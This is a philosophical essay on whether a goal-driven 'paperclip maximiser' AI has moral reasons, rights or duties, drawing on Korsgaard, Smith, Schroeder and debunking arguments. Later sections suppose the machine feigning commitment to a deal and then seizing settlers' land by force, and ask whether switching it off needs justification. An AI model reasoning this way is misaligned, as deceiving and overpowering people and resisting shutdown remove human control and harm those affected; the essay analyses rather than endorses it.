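Christine Korsgaard's *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021) restates an argument she has developed from Immanuel Kant since the 1980s. Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello. She couldn't rationally pursue this unless she thought it worth doing. Korsgaard thinks the things people happen to want aren't valuable just in themselves, so the cello must matter because it matters to the woman. In treating it as worthwhile for that reason, she treats her own power of choice as able to make things worthwhile, and so values herself. Kant called this power "humanity", a slightly misleading name here because a machine might have the same power.

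Korsgaard reports that readers have long doubted that something must be valuable because other valuable things depend on it. A famine, for instance, might make a relief worker's courage valuable and still be entirely bad. Korsgaard now answers that valuing a person normally consists in treating what they care about as important. On this view, a woman who treats the cello as important just because she cares about it already values herself. This seems reasonable, though it makes "valuing oneself" mean less than it seems to. A machine that made paperclips all day would apparently value itself in this sense if it took paperclips to be worth making because of its own interest in them.

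Korsgaard's readers also ask why each person can't value only their own humanity. In earlier lectures, she agreed that consistency alone doesn't rule this out. It can require me to grant that your desires give you reasons, just as mine do for me, but we might still be "eternally at odds". This is very close to the objection to the last step of Gewirth's argument. Korsgaard's solution was to deny that reasons are private.

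Korsgaard's idea that reasons are public is modelled on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible for anyone else to understand. If a word stood for a sensation that only I could identify, there would be no difference between my using the word correctly and my merely thinking that I had. When a student asks to talk, and a teacher who is busy with a letter suggests three o'clock tomorrow, Korsgaard thinks they are reasoning together towards a shared decision, rather than each consulting a private list of reasons and announcing the result.

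She also applied this to cruelty. If you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise you would resent it and would think the other person ought to stop. You would think so because you are a person, and I am a person too. She claimed that you must then recognise an obligation to stop, even if you carry on.

But anyone can understand a reason without thereby having a reason to act on it. A chess player may understand why her opponent is attacking her king, but this gives her no reason to help with the attack. The student and teacher cooperate easily because each already accepts that the other's time matters. The question about torment likewise depends on the listener resenting such treatment. If somebody asked the paperclip maximiser how it would like to be tormented, it could truthfully reply that it would prevent anything that reduced the number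 of paperclips and wouldn't mind the rest. It need not think that anybody who damaged it was doing wrong.

The machine may also be the wrong kind of agent to have the obligations Korsgaard describes. She thinks humans are the only animals with moral duties, because only they can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. A machine that examined its plans but never its goal would be more like the other animals in this respect. People might still owe it something if it can feel, because Korsgaard now extends her argument to all animals that can feel. If it feels nothing, it would probably have no duties and be owed none.

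### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's approach is a form of constitutivism, which holds that certain standards come with being an agent, much as certain rules come with playing chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is closer to not playing chess than to playing it badly. On Korsgaard's later version, acting means unifying oneself, so anyone who acts already has that aim and is subject to its standards.

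David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replies by imagining a "shmagent", which moves about and gets things done but has no interest in making itself into a unified self. When somebody points out that it therefore isn't an agent, it says that it is happy being a shmagent. Enoch argues that the standards of agency give someone reasons only if they have some reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess give someone a reason to keep rooks on straight lines only if they have some reason to play chess. The constitutivist would need to supply this reason to be an agent first, but reasons were supposed to come from agency.

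Constitutivists often answer that nobody can quit being an agent the way they can quit a game of chess. Even deciding to give up acting is an action, and anyone who demands a reason to be an agent is already trying to act for reasons. But someone can be unable to leave a game and still have no reason to care about it. A prisoner forced to play chess all day could know the rules perfectly and sensibly wonder why he should try to win.

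The answer is weaker still when applied to the paperclip maximiser, because it depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them, the machine must be one to make paperclips, but this definition doesn't mention anyone else's freedom. If being an agent also involves regarding oneself as one person among others, the definition has moral content, but the machine could plan brilliantly without regarding itself that way or considering whether Enoch's opponents were right.

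### Agents that help and don't interfere

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) tries a different way of arguing from agency to morality. He had argued in a 1994 book that perfectly rational agents would all end up with the same moral desires, but he now calls that attempt a failure. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's arguments as carefully as possible, yet Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon ends up believing in non-utilitarian duties. Smith can't say which of them has reasoned badly without first assuming which moral view is true.

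His new argument starts from kinds of thing that come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that gets plenty of nourishment at its host's expense. Ideal agents, Smith thinks, do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly, which means they would still manage it if circumstances changed. Suppose that an agent's reasons depended only on its own desires, once these were coherent and well informed. Several things could get in its way:

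- It might be too weak-willed to carry out its plans.
- Its future self might want something different and undo them.
- Other agents might interfere.

Self-control helps with weakness of will. To deal with the other obstacles, Smith proposes that every ideal agent has two further desires. It wants all agents, including its own future self, to have the abilities they need to achieve their aims. It also wants not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, unless that person's aims require interfering with someone else. Agents with these desires would frustrate one another's plans much less often. Smith concludes that everybody has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want.

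Ideal agents need not agree about anything else. Smith once worried that people's other desires were arbitrary, but he now thinks this leaves each person free to decide how to live. One ideal agent could therefore devote its spare time to making paperclips, and the others could ignore the paperclips. Smith admits that his argument is very vague about what counts as helping and how strong each reason is. He suggests that people settle some of this by agreeing on social rules.

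A more serious difficulty is that my desire not to interfere protects your plans, not mine. The paperclip maximiser would be better off among helpful agents, but being helpful wouldn't necessarily make its own plans safer. It could also protect its plans by dominating everyone. Smith replies that domination is fragile, because the agent might easily have been weaker than its rivals. That is true of most human tyrants, but less obviously true of a superintelligence that has already disarmed everyone else.

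Smith also stipulates that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who would never interfere with them. The lack of interference makes their success more secure, but it seems odd to judge how good an agent is partly by its neighbours. Smith's own example of the parasite suggests a further problem, since an excellent parasite doesn't spare its host, and no one infers that it has a reason to become more excellent. Smith would have to explain why the machine has a reason to become an ideal agent, which is more or less what Enoch asks.

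### Reasons that any desire would support

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), the philosopher Mark Schroeder accepts that all reasons depend on desires but argues that practically any desire might support some of them, so agents don't need a particular desire to have those reasons. In his simplest example, Susan has a reason to go to the lounge because there is coffee there and she wants some. She also wants to talk about philosophy, and philosophers tend to gather where there is coffee, so she would have a reason to go even if she didn't want coffee. Schroeder suggests that a vast number of desires support moral reasons in this way. On this view, if Katie needs help, everyone has a reason to help her, because doing so would further almost any aim at least a little.

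Schroeder illustrates how this could work with a reason for belief. Mary wants new shoes. A mistake about any subject might lead her to further mistakes, one of which might stop her getting the shoes. Her desire for shoes therefore gives her a reason to believe any given claim only if it is true. For Schroeder, a desire gives someone a reason to act if the action makes the desired result even slightly more likely than doing nothing would.

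Daan Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, objects that "doing nothing" is unclear. If it means sitting still, nobody could ever have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. If it means doing something else, whether someone has a reason depends on what that something else is. Suppose a machine wants a million paperclips by midnight, and Katie, a mechanic, might repair one of its presses if it helped her.

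| What the machine does | Chance of a million paperclips by midnight |
|---|---|
| Stands idle | 40% |
| Helps Katie | 41% |
| Starts another furnace | 60% |

The machine has a reason to help Katie when the alternative is standing idle, but not when the alternative is starting the furnace. Even this example favours Schroeder, because most desires, as Evers points out, have so little to do with Katie that helping her wouldn't make them any more likely to be satisfied than doing something else would. A desire for ice cream is one example.

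Schroeder wants moral reasons to be weighty for everyone, so he would not accept that the machine has a reason to help Katie but a much better one to start the furnace. He thinks a reason's weight depends on further reasons for giving it weight, not on how strong the desire behind it is or how much the action would further that desire. He also thinks that only further reasons shared by every agent count. Evers gives the counterexample of someone who likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream, enjoys variety, and had chocolate yesterday. This person has an excellent reason to give more weight to their liking for vanilla today, but not every agent shares that reason. If personal reasons like this can count, the machine's interest in the furnace can outweigh its reason to help Katie.

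Even if Schroeder could fix this, many people would find his explanation disappointing. They think Mary should help Katie because Katie is in trouble, even if helping her had no effect on Mary's chances of getting new shoes.

### What people and the machine would owe each other

All these arguments have serious gaps, but if one of them succeeded and applied to the paperclip maximiser, people would need some justification for switching it off or locking it away, since either would prevent it from acting for any purpose. Rewriting its goal might need justification too. Gewirth's principle would protect the machine's freedom and the things it needs to act, such as power and repairs. On Smith's view, people would also have some reason to help it keep its abilities.

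The machine would have a claim to the general conditions for pursuing a goal, whether its goal was to make paperclips or staples. This would not require anyone else to want paperclips. A town can owe the members of a chess club the freedom to meet, and perhaps a fair chance to rent the hall, without having to take an interest in chess.

Korsgaard's view comes closest to implying more, because she says that people normally show that they value someone by conferring value on the things that person chooses. If people had to value the machine, perhaps they would have to treat its paperclips as worth making. But they would do so for the machine's sake, which isn't the same as adopting its goal. Korsgaard also argues that what is good for something depends on its nature. People who don't root around in straw, as pigs do, aren't missing anything good for them. On this view, people who are indifferent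 to paperclips needn't be missing anything either.

The machine would owe people the same kind of respect. It would be allowed to make paperclips from spare wire, but not from people's power stations or bodies. If it tried, people could stop it without violating its rights, because its right to act wouldn't include a right to destroy other agents. On Smith's view too, the reason not to interfere with someone doesn't hold when what they want requires interfering with others. A successful argument might therefore explain the authority that Carlsmith wanted for the person who says "Stop".

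The machine could ignore all this and remain highly capable. An accountant who steals from her clients breaks a duty to them, and may need to be very good at accounting to avoid being caught. A machine that dismantled a city for its steel could be violating the residents' rights while correctly predicting how much each building would yield. If Gewirth were right, the machine might also be contradicting itself about what it owed people, but it could still be right about the steel.

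## When another agent's values are evidence, or grounds for a bargain

A person can take account of another agent's values without caring about that agent or owing it anything. A gallery visitor may take a second look at a dull-looking painting because the crowd in front of it may have noticed something. Someone may keep a stamp she finds ugly because a collector will pay for it. The paperclip maximiser's devotion to paperclips might likewise be evidence that paperclips are worth wanting, or grounds for a bargain.

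### Disagreement between equals

*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill. Each works out the shares in their head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $49. In past disagreements, they have been right equally often. Nearly everyone thinks both friends should now be less confident. Philosophers call such friends "epistemic peers", meaning roughly that each thinks they are equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree.

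Philosophers disagree about how far someone's confidence should fall when she discovers that a peer disagrees with her. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, the most prominent "conciliatory" view is the equal weight view, on which peers should split the difference. So if one is sure that a claim is true and the other is sure that it is false, both should usually suspend judgement. On "steadfast" views, someone can sometimes reasonably keep her opinion despite the disagreement.

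The main argument for conciliating is that refusing can look like cheating. The friend who got $43 can't say, "The answer is $43, so you must have slipped this time," because that answer is in doubt. Conciliatory views therefore include a principle of independence, under which one must set aside one's own answer and the reasoning behind it when judging how reliable the other person is on the question. Without a rule like this, a woman could compare a hundred answers with an equally good friend, assume she was right whenever they differed, and conclude from the disagreements alone that she was much better at arithmetic.

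Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who believes the equal weight view must become less confident in it, because not everyone believes it. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the conciliatory view but reports that somebody has already written an "obituary" for it.

Another worry is that conciliating would leave people with few moral convictions, since thoughtful people disagree about so much. Vavova answers that disagreement calls for suspending judgement only when there is good reason to think the other person is a peer. Suppose a man who thinks abortion is permissible meets three people who think it is wrong. Ann shares all his other moral views. Beth is on the other side of politics and disagrees with him about many moral questions. Clarisse is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with him about every moral question.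 Ann's opinion should trouble him most and Clarisse's least, because he has to set aside whatever he and the other person dispute before he judges how reliable she is about morality, and with Clarisse this leaves him no basis for judging.

The philosopher Nathan King has objected that this is too lenient, because if the man can't tell whether he or Clarisse is more reliable, perhaps he shouldn't be confident in his opinion. Vavova replies that this standard is too strict. If someone disagreed with the man about everything, including whether grass is green, he would have no neutral ground for judging which of them was more reliable, and he would have to give up all his beliefs. That would be a general argument for scepticism, with little to do with disagreement. Her reply shows that he may keep his opinion, but it doesn't show that he is a better judge than Clarisse.

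*New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism* also finds that the usual argument from peers doesn't fit fundamental moral disagreements. It proposes a different argument, in which knowledge requires "adherence". Roughly, a person who knows something would still have believed it if circumstances had been slightly different.

A bare paperclip maximiser may well have no opinions about value, so it may not disagree with anyone. If it does have such opinions, it resembles Clarisse more than Ann. People should trust its arithmetic over their own, and probably its forecasts of the price of steel, because they can check its record on both. They have no similar record of its judgements about what is worth wanting. But that doesn't show that its values are worthless as evidence. To find out whether they are, an observer has to ask why the machine values paperclips.

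### What caused the valuing

An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and it tells an observer how much to change the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(the agent values paperclips | they are valuable) / P(the agent values paperclips | they are not)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that paperclips are worth wanting for their own sake. She learns that a company has built a machine to want paperclips. The machine would want them whether or not they were worth wanting, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

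Explorers then discover a species that has never had contact with the company or its machines. It has tried many ways of life and come to value paperclips. Suppose the chance of its coming to value them was 50% if paperclips are valuable and 10% if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 99 and the probability rises from 1% to 5/104, or about 4.8%.

| What the observer finds | Likelihood ratio | Probability that paperclips are valuable |
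|---|---|---|
| One machine built to want paperclips | 1 | 1% |
| Ten billion copies of that machine | 1 | 1% |
| One independent species | 5 | 4.8% |
| Two species with no contact with each other | 5 × 5 = 25 | 20.2% |
| Three such species | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 55.8% |

The number of agents who value something can therefore matter a great deal, but only if each came to value it in a way that depended on its merits. If the second species had copied the habit from the first, its agreement would add no evidence. For the same reason, a chatbot that learned from human writing that cruelty is wrong doesn't provide a second opinion the way an independent species would.

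Making a paperclip maximiser more intelligent doesn't make its values better evidence that paperclips are valuable, because a machine built to want paperclips would want them however intelligent it was. If engineers had instead built a machine to find out what is valuable, and it had settled on paperclips after a long inquiry, its conclusion would be some evidence in their favour, and the machine's intelligence would make that evidence stronger. This difference would remain even if the two machines ran identical factories.

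The company's founders might also have chosen paperclips because they thought paperclips were valuable. The observer should then take the founders' opinion into account, but the machine's goal is no additional evidence that they were right.

A subjectivist about reasons can use the same test to ask whether the observer herself would want paperclips if she knew more and thought it over. Other people's tastes can be good evidence of what she would want, because people are so alike. If a friend who usually enjoys the same films as she does leaves the cinema in tears, the observer can expect the film to move her too. The machine shares none of her tastes, so its desire for paperclips is no evidence that she would come to want them.

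Even the independent species' regard for paperclips suggests only that they may have some merit. Once the species has explained what it sees in them, the observer can look for that merit herself. If she doesn't find any, the species' opinion should count for much less than before.

### The same test applied to people

Human values have causes too. A mother who thinks her child's welfare matters descends from a long line of animals that looked after their young, since those that didn't left fewer descendants. Natural selection would apparently have favoured her attitude whether or not children's welfare mattered independently of what anyone thought. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1 for her as well as for the machine. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

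*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia. But she no longer has good grounds for the belief.

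The best-known debunking argument is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against realism about value in general, not only about morality. She points out that people nearly everywhere think they have a greater duty to help their own children than to help strangers, and that they should return kindness with kindness. We would expect natural selection to produce these values. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them.

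A realist has to explain how natural selection is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, our evolved values could match that truth only by an extraordinary coincidence, like a boat reaching Bermuda with only the wind and tides to steer it. The realist could say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that a better one is that caring for children led to more surviving children, just as pulling a hand away from a hot surface prevents burns. Independent truths about value add nothing to that explanation.

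Street agrees that reflection has changed human values enormously since then. But she argues that people can test their values only against other values, so if most of those were mistaken to begin with, reflection can't reliably correct them.

She gives up realism rather than conclude that people are wrong to care about their children. If what is valuable depends on what people value, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led them away from.

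*Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (Vavova 2014) reviews many of the realists' replies. Thomas Nagel is so sure of moral realism that he infers that the Darwinian account of moral judgement must be false. Vavova compares this sort of reply to that of a patient who hears from her optometrist that she may be colour-blind and answers by pointing at something and naming its colour.

Enoch accepts the Darwinian account but assumes that survival is, on the whole, good. Natural selection led people to value survival and what contributes to it, so if he is right, their values are at least roughly correct. The match between their values and what is good would not be a coincidence, even though selection favours survival rather than truth. Erik Wielenberg argues similarly that any creature clever enough to believe it has rights has them, so evolution made people reliable on that point by making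 them clever.

These replies assume the truth of the kind of moral beliefs that the debunking argument questions. The paperclip maximiser could use the same form of argument. If paperclips are good, it is no coincidence that its values are right, because its builders made it want paperclips. This would convince nobody, so a realist has to explain why it is more reasonable to start by assuming that survival is good.

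Vavova's own reply is more promising. The optometrist's test results show that the patient is probably mistaken about colours, not just that she might be. To show that evolution has probably misled people about morality, a debunker likewise needs some idea of what morality requires. People worry that evolution made them too selfish, for instance, because they already think that other people matter. If they had to set aside every moral belief, they could not tell whether evolution had pushed them towards the truth or away from it.

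This fits the odds calculation, in which a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a person's confidence unchanged. The woman who took the pill can go back to what she thought about baobabs beforehand, but someone told to set aside all her values has no earlier opinion about value to go back to. Debunking arguments are therefore more convincing when they challenge a few values and leave the rest in place to judge those few by. Dale and Saad mention several such arguments, including one against the desire for retribution and one against people's bias towards their own species.

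They also describe an engineer who has misleading evidence that evolution has thoroughly corrupted all human values. Even if this debunking argument is unsound, it doesn't seem reasonable for her to build her own values into an AI system. She might instead tell the system to pursue whatever is truly valuable. But preferring that goal is also a value judgement, so a sufficiently sweeping debunking argument would undermine it too.

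If Vavova is right, people can keep valuing welfare, but the fact that they value it isn't evidence that should persuade a paperclip maximiser. Someone who wants to show that suffering matters does better to describe what suffering is like than to point out how many people dislike it.

### Trade without agreement

Two agents can bargain without either having an opinion about whether the other's goal is worth anything. Suppose a paperclip maximiser shares an island with human settlers who want only human welfare. Each side holds 50 units of ore-rich land and 50 units of fertile land. A unit of ore-rich land can produce either 3 paperclips or 1 unit of welfare, and a unit of fertile land can produce either 1 paperclip or 3 units of welfare.

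| | Paperclips | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Each side uses its own land | 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 | 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200 |
| The settlers exchange their ore-rich land for the machine's fertile land | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 |

Each side gets 50% more of what it wants, and neither has changed its goal. The settlers have a good reason to give up their ore-rich land, partly because the machine wants paperclips, but they would have just as good a reason if it wanted staples instead.

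An equal exchange isn't the only possible bargain. The settlers would still gain slightly if they traded all their ore-rich land for only 17 units of fertile land. They would then have 67 fertile units and 201 units of welfare, and the machine would have 333 paperclips. Which bargain they reach will depend on things like patience and strength, not on the merits of paperclips or welfare.

If both sides had cared equally about paperclips and welfare from the start, they would have used the island the same way, with paperclip factories on all the ore-rich land and farms on all the fertile land. Someone who saw only the factories and farms couldn't tell whether the settlers had adopted the machine's goal or just traded with it. The difference would appear only if the machine broke down for good and left the settlers the whole island. Settlers who had only traded would then turn all the land over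 to welfare and get 400 units, while settlers who had come to value paperclips as much as welfare would go on making 300 paperclips.

### When bargaining fails

Neither side gains from exchanging land if every unit is equally good for both purposes. A more serious problem is that one side may have a better option than trade. The machine gets 300 paperclips from the exchange but could make 400 with the whole island, so it would take the settlers' land if it could do so without losing anything. If a war would ruin more than a quarter of each kind of land, trade would be better for the machine even if it were certain to win. If a war would do no damage but leave the loser with nothing, the machine would prefer to fight only if its chance of winning was above 75%.

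Bostrom gives a similar warning about a machine that calculates digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that led to the most digits, but it would destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits that way. So a bargain protects the settlers only while they have something the machine can't get more easily by force. Bargaining also does nothing for those who have nothing to offer and no way to resist, however much they may suffer. Anyone who thinks a powerless machine or person deserves consideration needs a different argument.

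Lack of trust can prevent a bargain that would benefit both sides. The machine might be too weak to take the island this year but strong enough next year, once it has all the ore. The settlers foresee this and refuse to trade, so both sides are left with 200. Even if the machine sincerely says that it intends to keep the peace, the settlers know that it cares only about paperclips and that breaking its word next year will produce more of them.

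### Reasons to change one's own goals

An agent usually has reason to protect its goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill that would make him want to kill. But Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might deliberately change them:

- It needs others to trust it, so it adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal and lets them check that it has done so.
- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
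- It already wants to have certain goals. For example, it might want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- Part of its utility function takes up more storage or processing than it is worth. A paperclip maximiser with detailed rules for scoring paperclips made of some extremely rare metal might delete them.

The island example shows how the first of these can work. If the machine keeps its present goal unchanged, the settlers won't trade and it gets 200 paperclips. If it also comes to value keeping the agreement, strongly enough to outweigh the extra paperclips it could get by force, it gets 300. The change therefore serves its present goal. Next year it will pass up the chance to take the whole island, because by then it will care about keeping its word.

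This works only if the settlers can inspect the machine. Otherwise it would do better to pretend, collect its 300 paperclips and seize the rest of the island later. Bostrom suggests that agents who could change their goals openly might do so to enforce deals with one another.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt the goal of helping those agents, because this would be a sign that they were doing the same for it. But he points out that it could get the same result by acting, on each occasion, as if it had that goal. For the machine on the island, acting as if it valued the agreement isn't enough, because the settlers need to know what it will do when it no longer has anything to gain.

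People also change their goals on purpose. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they don't much like children now.

### The wrong kind of reason

People could even have a reason to adopt the machine's goal. Suppose the machine can tell who wants paperclips for their own sake, and will trade only with those people. A settler would then benefit greatly from wanting paperclips. But philosophers call this benefit a reason of the wrong kind, because it doesn't show that paperclips are worth wanting.

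The contrast is clearest with beliefs. If a millionaire offered a fortune to anyone who believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, people would have an excellent reason to take a pill that produced this belief, but the offer wouldn't be evidence about where baobabs grow. Most people also couldn't form the belief just by thinking about the money. They would need the pill or a hypnotist. Similarly, the settler may think at length about the trade and still see no value in paperclips.

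Some philosophers say the machine's offer gives her a reason only to do something, such as taking a pill that would make her want paperclips. Others think it also gives her a reason to want them, though a different sort of reason from the one she would have if paperclips had some merit. Both sides can agree that the offer doesn't reveal any such merit, any more than the threat from the gunman with the mind-reading device did.

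Someone can start with the wrong kind of reason for valuing something and later find the right kind. A lonely man might join a choir for the company, which is a good reason to join but not a reason to think the music beautiful. He might also hope to enjoy the singing so that the evenings aren't tedious. A year later, he may love the music for what he hears in it.

The distinction is harder to draw for goals than for beliefs. The right kind of reason for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, but there is no agreed equivalent for final goals. An objectivist can look for one in the features of the thing wanted. A subjectivist may have to say that most reasons to acquire a new final goal are benefits of having it, judged by the person's existing desires. On that view, the settler's reason to start wanting paperclips could be about as good as any reason to acquire a new final goal.

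Her reason to want paperclips would still depend on what she wants from the trade. If the machine later dropped its condition, she would lose that reason. The desire might remain, though, and she could keep making paperclips she no longer needed to make.
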